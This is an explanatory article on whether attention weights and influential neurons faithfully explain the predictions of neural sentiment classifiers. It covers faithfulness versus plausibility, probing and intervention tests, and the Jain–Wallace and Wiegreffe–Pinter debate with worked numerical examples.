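# Attention maps and influential neurons as explanations of sentiment classifiers

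## What is a sentiment classifier, and what would count as explaining its prediction?

A sentiment classifier is a model that assigns a text a sentiment label, such as positive or negative, or a star rating. Firms use these models to sort customer reviews. Researchers in natural language processing have long tested methods on the task because labelled reviews are plentiful and anyone can check the answers. From about 2015, most sentiment classifiers were neural networks, which compute a label using a very large set of numbers that are learned rather than chosen by hand. Two ways of explaining their predictions became popular. One shades the words of a text by their attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that set how much each position in the text counts. The other searches the network for the individual neurons that matter most. Judging either method requires knowing how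 the network gets from the text to the label and what the explanation is meant to show about that process.

### From words to a probability

*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) illustrates negation with a sentence from a film review that makes a good test case: "This film doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor." Nearly every emotional word in the sentence is favourable, but the sentence is negative because "n't" applies to everything after it.

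Suppose this sentence goes into a classifier of the type that *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) examined. Software first splits it into 17 tokens, counting each punctuation mark as a token and "doesn't" as two. The network then looks up a vector for each token in a learned table, the embedding matrix. At this point "wit" has the same vector it would have in any other review.

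Next, an encoder turns the 17 word vectors into 17 hidden states, h₁ to h₁₇. A hidden state is the vector a network computes at a word's position, and each coordinate of such an internal vector is called a neuron, or unit. The usual encoder in the attention studies is a BiLSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the text one token at a time and updates a running vector, using learned gates to set how much of the old content to keep at each step. A BiLSTM runs one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left, and joins their results at every position. The hidden state at "wit" can therefore carry information from "n't", five tokens back, and from "humor", which comes later. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) point out in *Staying True to Your Word* that an attention weight on that hidden state therefore concerns "wit" in its context, which here is the entire sentence.

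The third step reduces 17 vectors to one summary vector, s. A plain average will do, and Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, used one for their LSTM baseline:

s = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T, where T is the number of tokens.

An attention mechanism replaces the equal shares of 1/T with weights α₁ to α_T, which the network computes separately for each text. These weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and they give s = α₁h₁ + … + α_Th_T.

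The final layer, the output layer, multiplies each neuron of s by a learned output weight and adds the products to get a single score, z, called the logit. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the logit into the probability that the text is positive. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. If our sentence gets a logit of −2, the probability is about 0.12 and the label is "negative". A star-rating classifier computes five scores instead of one and converts them into five probabilities.

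Training adjusts all of these parts together so that the probabilities match the labels on the training reviews. Because it corrects only the final probability, it doesn't push the hidden states towards a form that people can read. Tutek and Šnajder point out that it also doesn't push the network to retain information about individual words. As a result, h₉, the hidden state at "wit", may contain little information about that word.

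Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, replace the token-by-token pass with a stack of layers. Each layer has several sets of attention weights, called "heads", that operate in parallel. Each position's vector takes in vectors from other positions, summed using these weights, and a small network then processes each position separately. A BiLSTM classifier of the kind described above has one set of attention weights per text, just before the output, while a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 sets, each with its own weights for every position.

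### The reviews

Most of the evidence comes from four collections of reviews. For the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), Socher and colleagues took 11,855 single sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes and used a parser to split them into phrases. Three annotators rated each of the 215,154 phrases on a slider, and the ratings fall into five classes from very negative to very positive. Most studies of explanation use a two-class version that drops the neutral sentences and merges the remaining four classes into negative and positive. IMDB contains 50,000 much longer film reviews, half of them positive, and includes only clear cases, with ratings of at most 4 or at least 7 out of 10.

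Zhang and colleagues built the Yelp and Amazon datasets from customer reviews. Each has one version labeled from one to five stars and another labeled positive or negative. They wrote that the positive/negative version of the Yelp dataset counts one and two stars as negative and three and four as positive, but they did not say what they did with five-star reviews.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Training examples |
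|---|---|---|---|
| SST (two-way) | single sentences, 19 tokens on average | positive / negative | 6,355 |
| IMDB | film reviews, 179 tokens on average | positive / negative | 25,000 |
| Yelp | customer reviews | two-way; five stars | 560,000; 650,000 |
| Amazon | product reviews | two-way; five stars | 3,600,000; 3,000,000 |

These tasks differ in difficulty. The BiLSTM of Jain and Wallace reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall, with 1 as the maximum) of 0.81 on SST and 0.88 on IMDB. Socher and colleagues write that a classifier that ignores word order can do well on long reviews by relying on a few strong words such as "awesome", but handles negation poorly in single sentences. Predicting exact star ratings is harder still. The LSTM that Zhang and colleagues trained mislabelled about 5% of the Yelp test reviews when there were two classes and 42% when there were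 five star ratings, so many explanations of its star ratings would be explanations of mistakes.

### Why people wanted explanations, and where they looked first

Misclassifying a film review does little harm, but the same design was also used for more serious tasks. Jain and Wallace ran theirs on hospital discharge summaries too, to detect diabetes and to distinguish two types of anaemia. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, motivate explanation more generally by noting that language-processing models had spread into health, commerce and law while remaining opaque. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, mention the practical motives of debugging and choosing between architectures. A developer may want to know, for instance, whether a classifier has learned words of praise or merely the names of characters from popular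 films.

Attention weights were the obvious place to look for an explanation. The network already computes them, and drawing them over the text takes a few lines of code. In a BiLSTM classifier, there is exactly one weight per token and the weights sum to 1, so they look like each token's share of responsibility for the prediction. Jain and Wallace cite a line from 2016 as the common view in the field: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models".

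Interpreting neurons had a longer history. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected the neurons of recurrent networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length or negation. A neuron might therefore track sentiment too. According to the same history, though, Geoffrey Hinton and others had shown in 1986 that networks can spread a concept across many units, which is a reason for caution.

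### Faithful and plausible explanations

A reader who sees our example sentence with "n't" shaded dark and the rest pale will probably find the shading a good explanation of the label "negative". That makes it plausible. It is faithful only if it shows what produced the prediction, regardless of whether the reader finds it convincing. The network may have relied on "care about" or the full stop instead.

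Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing convincing explanations with faithful ones is harmful. For example, a judge might see a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the forecast. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because the highlighted punctuation would warn them off bad predictions, even though every explanation would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings of an explanation nor the performance of the people who use it can measure faithfulness. Raters can't check an explanation against how the model works, because if they could see that, they wouldn't need the explanation.

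Faithfulness is easily confused with plausibility. Tutek and Šnajder begin with the standard definition, that a faithful measure represents the true reasoning behind the decision. To make this more precise, they call an attention distribution faithful if most of its weight lies on words that a human reader would judge relevant to the task. This second definition describes plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard.

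Tests of faithfulness that don't use human judges measure a proxy for it, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the tests in use. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method fails if it explains two such models differently. The second applies the same idea to a single model and a pair of similar inputs. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. This assumption is the basis for the erasure test, which deletes the supposedly important words and checks whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse any of the three, and our sentence gives a reason to doubt independence, since the contribution of "wit" depends entirely on whether "n't" precedes it.

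They also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so must lose something. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs. A method might, in their view, be faithful enough for film-review sentiment but not for question answering. No agreed scale for measuring faithfulness has emerged. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

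### Four claims about a component

A researcher who says that a neuron "detects sentiment", or that a hidden state "drives" the prediction, could be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

**Sentiment can be read from the component.** The evidence for this comes from a probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the model's activations and tests on fresh reviews. The probe's accuracy needs a baseline, because *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes extracted a fair amount of information even from networks with random weights, and others in which a powerful probe memorised its training labels. A good score after such checks shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer from inside models that had given a wrong one.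 A failed probe shows even less, since it is poor evidence that the information is absent (*Representation in large language models*, 2025). In a sentiment classifier, a probe on the summary vector is almost certain to succeed, because the output layer already reads sentiment from that vector using a weighted sum.

**The component's activity correlates with the prediction.** The researcher records the component's value over many reviews and correlates it with the model's output. This output may be wrong, so if the model makes errors, this claim can be true while the previous one is false, or the reverse. The reviews should vary in length, subject and style, because a neuron that responds to exclamation marks will look like a sentiment neuron in any collection where positive reviews contain more of them. Even a perfect correlation doesn't show that the component affects the prediction. For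 example, a neuron in the summary vector could equal 1 for every positive prediction and −1 for every negative one, but have an output weight of zero. A probe would read the predicted sentiment from it without error, but removing the neuron would not change the prediction.

**Changing the component changes the prediction.** Only an intervention can support this claim. Researchers alter the component, hold the rest of the input fixed, run the remainder of the network and compare the outputs. They may erase the component, for example, or give it the value it took on a different text, which is called activation patching. A component can affect the prediction without carrying any information about sentiment. If a neuron equals 1 on every review and has an output weight of 2, setting it to zero lowers every review's logit by 2. A review with a logit of 1 (a probability of 0.73) then drops to −1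 (0.27) and changes its label, even though the neuron never distinguished one review from another. The choice of replacement value therefore matters, and Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that setting activations to zero is hard to justify for most units, since zero need not be their resting value.

An intervention that has no effect doesn't conclusively rule out a cause either. Mueller borrows a standard example from philosophy, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would have broken it. If one rock is taken away, the bottle still breaks, so testing one rock at a time finds no cause. Two neurons that feed into a third can behave the same way if either is enough to push the third to its maximum activation. Mueller concedes that effects inside networks more often add up, in which case each neuron shows some influence of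 its own, but a study that records only whether the label flipped may still miss it.

**The component plays a known part in a mechanism.** Mueller, following the literature on causality, defines a mechanism as a chain of causes from the input to the output. For our sentence, a researcher might propose a neuron that responds to negation and reverses the effect of the favourable words after it. To support this, the researcher would have to show that "n't" activates the neuron, that the neuron changes the hidden states at "cleverness" and "wit", and that those changes lower the logit. The account should then predict how the model handles negated sentences that were not used to develop it.

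Testing each link separately would still not show that the first event in a chain affects the last, because causal dependence does not always carry through. In an example Mueller repeats, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because he ducked, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a neuron may respond to "n't" and feed a second neuron that lowers the logit, while a parallel route raises the logit by the same amount, leaving the prediction unchanged.

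## How do attention weights become a picture of the words that matter?

A BiLSTM classifier with attention adds up its hidden states using the weights α₁ to α_T. Sentiment models often compute those weights with additive attention, a method that came from machine translation. The formula, as Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, give it, uses a learned matrix W and two learned vectors, b and c:

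u_t = tanh(W h_t + b)

α_t = exp(u_t · c) / Σ_j exp(u_j · c)

s = Σ_t α_t h_t

The first line passes each hidden state through a small learned layer, in which tanh squeezes every coordinate to between −1 and 1. The dot product of the layer's output with the context vector c gives each position a single number, its attention score. The second line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The third line is the same weighted sum as before.

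W, b and c are the same for every text. *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) compares c to a fixed query, "what is the informative word", but the training data don't mark which words are informative. The values of c start out random, and training adjusts them only to improve the predicted labels.

Suppose a review has four words with attention scores of 1.1, 0, 1.6 and 0. Their exponentials are about 3, 1, 5 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 10, gives weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Adding 7 to all four scores would leave the weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A weight therefore shows only how a word's score compares with those of the other words in the same text. In *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, Sun and Lu (2020) found a three-word text in SST, "is this progress",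 in which every word had a negative attention score. "Progress" still got the largest weight because its score was the highest of the three.

### Drawing the weights

Attention maps usually shade words with higher weights darker. In an IMDB review of average length, 179 tokens, equal weights would be about 0.006 each, and a program that reserved black for a weight of 1 would leave the page almost white. The program therefore has to stretch the scale, for instance by giving the largest weight in each text the darkest shade. Two equally dark words in different reviews may then have very different weights.

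Readers also misjudge the shading. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), irrelevant features such as word length affected laypeople's judgments of how important words were, even though the shading showed the importance directly. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) that the shading of neighboring words also changes how important a word seems. These problems affect any importance score shown as shading, even a perfectly faithful one.

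### Three early models

Yang and colleagues designed their hierarchical attention network (HAN) for long reviews. At the first of its two levels, an encoder processes each sentence in both directions, and additive attention combines the hidden states of its words into a sentence vector. At the second, another encoder processes the sentence vectors, and an attention layer with its own context vector combines the resulting hidden states into one vector for the review. Yang and colleagues wrote that attention "provides insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision".

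Their maps show sentence weights in red and word weights in blue. If p_s is the weight of the sentence and p_w the weight of the word within it, the depth of blue is √p_s · p_w. They took the square root so that important words in unimportant sentences would stay visible. For example, a word with weight 0.5 in a sentence with weight 0.04 gets a value of 0.1, instead of the 0.02 that the plain product would give. This is a sensible way to make the maps legible, but the network doesn't compute this value.

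Yang and colleagues show maps of two Yelp reviews, one with five stars and the other with one. The model classified both correctly, and words such as "delicious" and "terrible" stand out. The five-star review also contains "I don't even like scallops", which got little weight. They concluded that the model had used the context to recognise the review as positive and therefore ignored these words. The map shows the low weight but not the reason for it, so their explanation is a guess. They don't explain how they picked the reviews, and the same model mislabelled about 32% of the Yelp 2013 test set.

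They also plotted the weights of the word "good" across the whole Yelp 2013 test set, separately for each star rating. In one-star reviews the weights cluster near zero, and they shift upwards as the rating rises. "Bad" shows the opposite trend. This is much better evidence that the weights depend on context than two reviews are, but it is still a correlation between weights and ratings. Some of that correlation may come from words competing for weight within a sentence. If a one-star review puts "good" next to a strongly negative word with a high attention score, the weight of "good" falls even if its own score stays the same.

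*Attention-based LSTM for Aspect-level Sentiment Classification* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2016) covers a task in which one sentence can have several labels. For example, "The appetizers are ok, but the service is slow" is negative about the service but not about the food. The model takes a sentence and an aspect, such as "service", and should give more weight to the words that bear on that aspect.

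The formula they print for their simpler version, AT-LSTM, can't do this. It gives word t the attention score

w₁ · tanh(W_h h_t) + w₂ · tanh(W_v v_a),

where v_a is the aspect's vector and w₁ and w₂ are the two parts of a learned vector. The second term is the same for every word, so softmax cancels it and the aspect has no effect on the weights. In their fuller version, ATAE-LSTM, the aspect does have an effect, because they also attach its vector to every word vector before the LSTM reads the sentence.

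In both versions, information can also reach the output without passing through the attention weights. Wang and colleagues add the LSTM's last hidden state to the weighted sum because, they report, this works better in practice. That state can carry information from the entire sentence, and a map of the weights does not show what it contributes.

Their maps follow the rule "the darker the more important". For the aspect "food", the model gave high weight to "tasteless" and "too sweet" in a complaint about a fajita. They write that attention "obviously" finds the important parts of a sentence, and their evidence is two shaded sentences. To show the model's advantages, they then discuss three more sentences, all chosen from cases that a plain LSTM gets wrong.

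Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017) used 30 sets of attention weights per review in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, each producing its own summary vector. They reasoned that a long text has several parts that matter and that one weighted sum tends to pick out only one of them. To draw a single map, they added up the 30 weights on each word and rescaled the totals to sum to 1. The layers that follow receive all 30 summary vectors (18,000 numbers) and can treat each vector differently. The map counts all 30 sets of weights equally, so a word may look dark because of weights that hardly affect the prediction.

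Lin and colleagues chose their examples more carefully than the other two groups. They drew five one-star and five five-star reviews at random from the test set, but only from reviews for which the model was more than 80% confident of the label, so the maps show little about doubtful cases or middling ratings. They also reported a failure, a long review in which most of the weight fell on "so much fun" and little on "highly recommend" or "amazing food". They concluded that the model had missed relevant phrases, but it may equally have needed only one of them. Their reading assumes that the map is accurate and that the model should use whatever a person would use, which is a judgement about plausibility.

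A training choice also affects how sharp these maps look. Lin and colleagues add a penalty, ‖AAᵀ − I‖², where each row of A holds one set of weights. The penalty is small when each set puts nearly all its weight on one word and that word differs between sets. They observed that maps of Yelp reviews were more focused with the penalty and suggested that the penalty was the cause. A map with a few dark words may therefore reflect the penalty as much as the review.

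All three groups measured accuracy, and each reported a comparison that helps to isolate the effect of attention:

| Model and data | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| HAN, Yelp 2013, five ratings | 67.0% | 68.2% |
| HAN, IMDB, ten ratings | 47.8% | 49.4% |
| ATAE-LSTM, restaurant aspects, three labels | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| ATAE-LSTM, laptop aspect terms, three labels | 68.9% | 68.7% |
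| Lin and colleagues, Yelp, five ratings | 62.0% | 64.2% (61.7% without the penalty) |

The gains from attention are small and not universal. HAN beat the best earlier model on Yelp 2013 by 3.1 points, but 1.9 of those came from the two-level design with uniform weights. The restaurant test set has 973 labelled aspects, so a gain of 1.5 points is about 15 of them. Without the penalty, Lin and colleagues' model did slightly worse than a BiLSTM that takes the maximum of each neuron across positions.

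Even a large gain would show only that a network with learned weights classifies reviews better on average. A map of a single review implies, as Serrano and Smith explain, that an item with a higher weight than another was more important to the model's output. None of the three groups tested this implication.

### How the practice spread

Later work copied the format, sometimes with bolder conclusions. *Improving Review Representations with User Attention and Product Attention for Sentiment Classification* (2018) shows two maps for each Yelp review, one from weights that depend on the reviewer and one from weights that depend on the product. In "we love the ambiance and how cool this place is", "love" is shaded darkest in the first map and "cool" in the second. The paper presents a few such reviews as evidence that the model captures both a user's preferences and a product's characteristics.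 *Text Classification with Lexicon from PreAttention Mechanism* (2020) also uses shaded texts as evidence, chosen at random from three datasets. Words like "horrible" and "better" got more weight, which, according to the paper, "proves" that the attention mechanism can learn the emotional tendencies of sentences.

*Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) measures how closely attention maps resemble human reading. The researchers used a sentiment dictionary to mark the positive and negative words in each sentence, then compared the share of attention on those words with eye-tracking data from human readers and with random weights. On one of the two datasets, the model's attention was more concentrated than the readers' gaze on negative words in negative texts and on positive words in positive texts. The comparison doesn't test whether the maps are faithful.

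*Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes drawing a map for each document as the usual way of using attention weights to interpret a model, but considers it fragile. Users can easily find counterexamples, such as a model that attends to punctuation or to words like "the", and a human expert must decide whether the highlighted words are important to the prediction.

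### Four words, worked through

The trouble with reading a map as a ranking of importance shows up in a very short review, "dull plot superb acting". Take the classifier with a single summary vector and an output layer that computes a weighted sum, and let v be the vector of output weights. Leaving out any constant term, the logit is

z = v · s = v · (Σ_t α_t h_t) = Σ_t α_t (v · h_t).

The last expression splits the logit into one part per word. Each part is the attention weight multiplied by v · h_t, the word's sentiment score, which is positive if the hidden state at that word favours the label "positive" and negative if it favours "negative". Suppose the network computes these values:

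| Word | Attention weight | Sentiment score | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |
| plot | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| superb | 0.5 | +3 | +1.5 |
| acting | 0.1 | +1 | +0.1 |

The contributions add up to a logit of 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73 that the review is positive. An attention map uses only the second column of the table, so it shades "superb" darkest and "dull" next. "Dull" was the only word that counted against the label "positive", but a reader who takes darker shading to mean stronger support would conclude that it was the second-best reason for the label. "Plot" and "acting" get the same pale shade, though "acting" adds a little to the logit and "plot" adds nothing.

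If all four sentiment scores had the opposite sign, the logit would be −1.0, the probability would be 0.27 and the label would change to "negative", but the map would be identical. No colour scale can fix this, because attention weights are never negative and the information about direction is in the sentiment scores. It would take separate tests to find out whether different weights could give the same prediction and what happens if someone deletes a word.

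The split into words is exact only for this simple design. In HAN it works for sentences but not for words, because the second encoder transforms the sentence vectors before the final sum. Wang and colleagues add the last hidden state to the weighted sum and then apply tanh, and Lin and colleagues put a hidden layer between the summary vectors and the output. In those two models, each position's contribution to the logit depends on the other positions, and its attention weight is even less informative about that contribution. Even in the simple design, the −2 is the contribution of the hidden state at "dull", not of the word by itself.

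*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) takes the part of the input with the largest explanation weight, ignoring sign, and checks whether that weight correctly indicates if the part supports or suppresses the prediction. Methods whose weights all have one sign, such as raw attention, did worst. Combining attention with gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes, greatly reduced the problem. The tests included questions about images, so the problem isn't limited to reviews.

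### Attention scores and polarity scores

Sun and Lu make the same separation, calling the sentiment score a polarity score, and derive the same equation for the logit. They then study how training changes each quantity. Most of their analysis concerns a simplified model without an encoder. Word vectors go straight into the attention layer, so each word keeps the same attention score and the same polarity score wherever it appears. The attention score is the dot product of the word vector with a context vector, divided by a number λ that the researcher chooses.

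When a word's attention score rises, the logit changes at a rate equal to the word's attention weight times the difference of its polarity score minus the current logit. For "superb" in the four-word review this is 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1.0, and for "dull" it is 0.3 × (−2 − 1) = −0.9. If the review is labeled positive, training adjusts the attention scores to increase the logit, so it raises the score of "superb" and lowers that of "dull". In a negative review, training adjusts them to decrease the logit, so it raises the score of "dull". Since "dull" presumably occurs mostly in negative reviews, it ends up with a high attention score too. The attention score of a word that is equally common in both kinds of review rises little.

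Attention maps of reviews often look right because training tends to give high attention scores to words strongly associated with either label, and people notice the same words. In the experiments with λ set to 10, both positive and negative words in SST, IMDB and a set of newsgroup posts generally had higher attention scores than neutral words, while their polarity scores had opposite signs. Sun and Lu found a similar pattern on SST with additive attention. Positive words in SST also tended to get lower weights than negative ones, so complaints in a mixed SST review could be shaded darker than praise, whatever the review's label.

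The pattern depends on λ. When λ was 100, positive words in SST had lower attention scores than neutral ones, so a map would have given less emphasis to the praise in a favourable review. Accuracy was 81.2%, only slightly below the 82.2% reached when λ was 10. When λ is 10,000, the attention weights are almost equal and the model in effect averages its word vectors, yet it classified 89.3% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 89.2% when λ was 10. Sun and Lu attribute this to the polarity scores, which become large enough during training to determine the prediction without the attention weights.

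## If another attention map gives the same prediction, does the first one explain it?

Sun and Lu's simplified model classified IMDB reviews equally well with varied attention weights and with nearly equal ones. Jain and Wallace had already asked whether a model's output for a single review would have been the same if the attention had fallen on other words. Their opening example is a negative film review containing the words "what a waste of time". Their BiLSTM gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention map emphasised "waste". They then found weights that emphasised "was" and left the probability at 0.01. If both maps are read as explanations, they attribute the label to different words, and Jain and Wallace argued that both words can't be responsible.

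"Attention is not Explanation" argues that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. It tests both expectations on SST and IMDB, and also on tweets, news articles, hospital notes and two kinds of task that involve a pair of texts.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

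Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures. Gradient saliency measures how fast the output changes as a word's vector is scaled up slightly. They held the attention weights fixed while computing it and ignored its sign, so a word that lowers the probability counts as much as one that raises it. Leave-one-out removes a word from the text, reruns the whole model and records how much the output changes.

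They measured that movement by total variation distance (TVD). For two sets of label probabilities p and q,

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|.

With two labels, this is the difference in the probability of "positive". If that probability goes from 0.73 to 0.27, the difference is 0.46.

To compare two rankings of the words in a text, they used Kendall's tau (τ). It takes every pair of words and checks whether both measures put the two words in the same order. Leaving ties aside,

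τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

The maximum τ is 1, and unrelated rankings give a τ of about 0. A sentence of 19 tokens, the SST average, has 171 pairs of tokens. A τ of 0.4 means that the two measures agree on the order of about 120 pairs, or 70%, compared with 50% by chance, and disagree on about 51.

The table gives the mean τ for each of the two labels, negative first.

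| Comparison | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.37, 0.37 |
| Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.65, 0.66 |

The averaging encoder in the last row processes each word separately, so each hidden state depends on one word only. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM did worse because its hidden states can reflect the whole text. But the averaging encoder's structure guarantees some of its better score. When the attention weights are held fixed, a word's gradient in that model is its attention weight multiplied by other factors, so the two rankings are bound to resemble each other. In a BiLSTM, changing one word's vector can alter the hidden state at every position, so the gradient is not tied to a single weight.

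Attention weights had a statistically significant correlation with the gradients in nearly every IMDB review, compared with about 59% of SST sentences. This difference is due more to the length of the reviews than to stronger agreement. A review of 179 tokens has almost 16,000 pairs of tokens, enough to distinguish even a weak correlation from chance.

Kendall's tau also has a weakness that Jain and Wallace acknowledge. It counts every pair of words equally, but most words in a long review hardly matter, so much of the disagreement may be about how to rank the unimportant ones. They reply that the same noise should affect the comparison between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. They concede that attention might still agree with both measures about the top few words, and that nobody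 can say objectively how high the correlation ought to be.

A more basic objection is that neither comparison measure is known to be right. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) cites Neely and colleagues, who concluded that researchers should not use agreement between explanation methods as a test unless they have a proper ground truth. The measures are also unstable. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes three criteria of faithfulness that can rank the same two explanations differently. In *ICE* (2026), attention in the language model GPT-2 had a win rate of 60.6% on two-way SST, faithful on that paper's scale, when the test deleted words. The rate fell to 52.4%, close to random, when the test replaced them with retrieved text. Leave-one-out also deletes words, so its scores may partly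 reflect how the model handles text with missing words.

The low correlations show that attention weights and the other two measures can't all be ranking words by the same kind of importance, but they don't show which ranking is wrong. Wiegreffe and Pinter still found this part of the work convincing, and criticized the second test instead.

### Shuffled weights and searched weights

In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states and the output layer fixed and replaced only the attention weights. They first randomly shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median TVD from the original output. The median was 0.006 for the "waste of time" review. Across the datasets, they found many texts whose output barely changed even though one position had held a large share of the weight. A map of such a text would suggest that a few words decided the label, even though moving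 the weight elsewhere made little difference.

They then searched for the most different weights they could find. To compare two sets of weights, α and β, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how far each set is from their average, m = (α + β)/2:

JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α‖m) + ½ KL(β‖m), where KL(α‖m) = Σ_t α_t ln(α_t / m_t).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The JSD is 0 when the two sets of attention weights are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when no word has weight in both.

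For each text, Jain and Wallace used an optimiser to find several sets of weights as far as possible from the original and from one another, with a heavy penalty for changing the output by more than 0.01. The new weights were often close to the maximum divergence from the original. For an SST sentence about a "meandering inarticulate and ultimately disappointing film", they changed the output by 0.005. Jain and Wallace had thought that a map with most of its weight on one word might be harder to replace, but they found only a weak tendency for this.

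The clearest exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When the model had predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those notes are very strong evidence for the diagnosis, so the predicted probability drops when they receive little attention weight.

### Why other weights exist

In the simple classifier with one summary vector, the existence of other weights follows from algebra. Any replacement weights have to satisfy two equations:

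Σ_t α_t = 1 and Σ_t α_t (v · h_t) = z.

The first condition keeps the weights summing to 1, and the second keeps the logit the same. With T words there are T unknowns, so T − 2 degrees of freedom remain unless all the sentiment scores v · h_t are equal, in which case any weights give the same logit. Softmax gives every word some weight, so the weights can always move at least slightly in each of these directions. An average SST sentence leaves 17 degrees of freedom and an average IMDB review leaves 177. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same point less formally. They argue that a model can combine 179 numbers into one in many ways, so it is no surprise that Jain and Wallace found the alternative attention maps they were looking for.

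"Dull plot superb acting", with sentiment scores of −2, 0, 3 and 1, has two degrees of freedom. All of these weights give a logit of 1.0:

| dull | plot | superb | acting | JSD from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 (original) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.08 |

The second row puts all the weight on "acting", whose sentiment score happens to equal the logit. The third would shade "plot" darkest, though that word contributes nothing. A reader would probably prefer the last map to the original because it shades only the two emotional words, but the network never computed those weights.

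Counting degrees of freedom doesn't show how much the maps can differ. Suppose the four sentiment scores stayed the same but the original weights gave a logit of 2.9. "Superb" has a score of 3 and the next highest score is 1, so "superb" would need at least 95% of the weight in any replacement. There would still be two degrees of freedom, but all the permitted maps would look alike. This may be what happened with the positive diabetes notes.

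For confident predictions, however, the attention map can change more than the algebra suggests, because Jain and Wallace's limit of 0.01 applied to the probability rather than the logit. If a review has a probability of 0.998, its logit can fall from 6.2 to 4.4 before the probability drops by 0.01, and it can rise by any amount.

Shuffling the attention weights is a harder test than searching for a different set. Different arrangements of the original four weights give logits from −0.6 to 1.6, so a shuffle can change this review's label. If a review has one dominant weight and most shuffles barely change its output, its positions must have similar sentiment scores, or scores all so far on one side of zero that the probability hardly moves. The position of the dominant weight then has little effect on the output, which is a causal finding about the model as trained. A search shows only that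 an optimiser with access to the hidden states could find another combination of weights that gives the same prediction.

### "An explanation" or "the explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter made two objections to the second test. One is that Jain and Wallace chose new attention weights for each text separately, without looking for parameters that would produce them. The network computes the weights from the hidden states using the same parameters for every text, and it learns those parameters together with the encoder and the output layer. To put all the weight on "acting", the attention layer would have to give that hidden state a much higher score than the others, and the same parameters would also determine the weights in thousands of other reviews. Such a model might not exist, or might classify badly. Jain and Wallace also note that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights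 they found.

The other objection is that people use attention as "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding another explanation does not make the first one false. This objection has some merit. In the original run of the four-word review, the network did multiply the sentiment score of "superb" by 0.5 and add 1.5 to the logit, and that remains true even if other weights would give the same prediction. Jain and Wallace's result counts against a different claim, that the review got its label because the attention fell on "superb" rather than elsewhere. People can easily read an attention map that way, but the claim is false if the label would have been the same with the attention on "acting".

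Sarthak Jain answered the objections in a blog post, which he and Sarah Wiegreffe later summarised in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023). According to the talk, Jain accepted that the right thing to test is the attention model rather than a single map, but asked why papers then show maps of a handful of examples. He also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, and asked whether attention shows which of them the model used.

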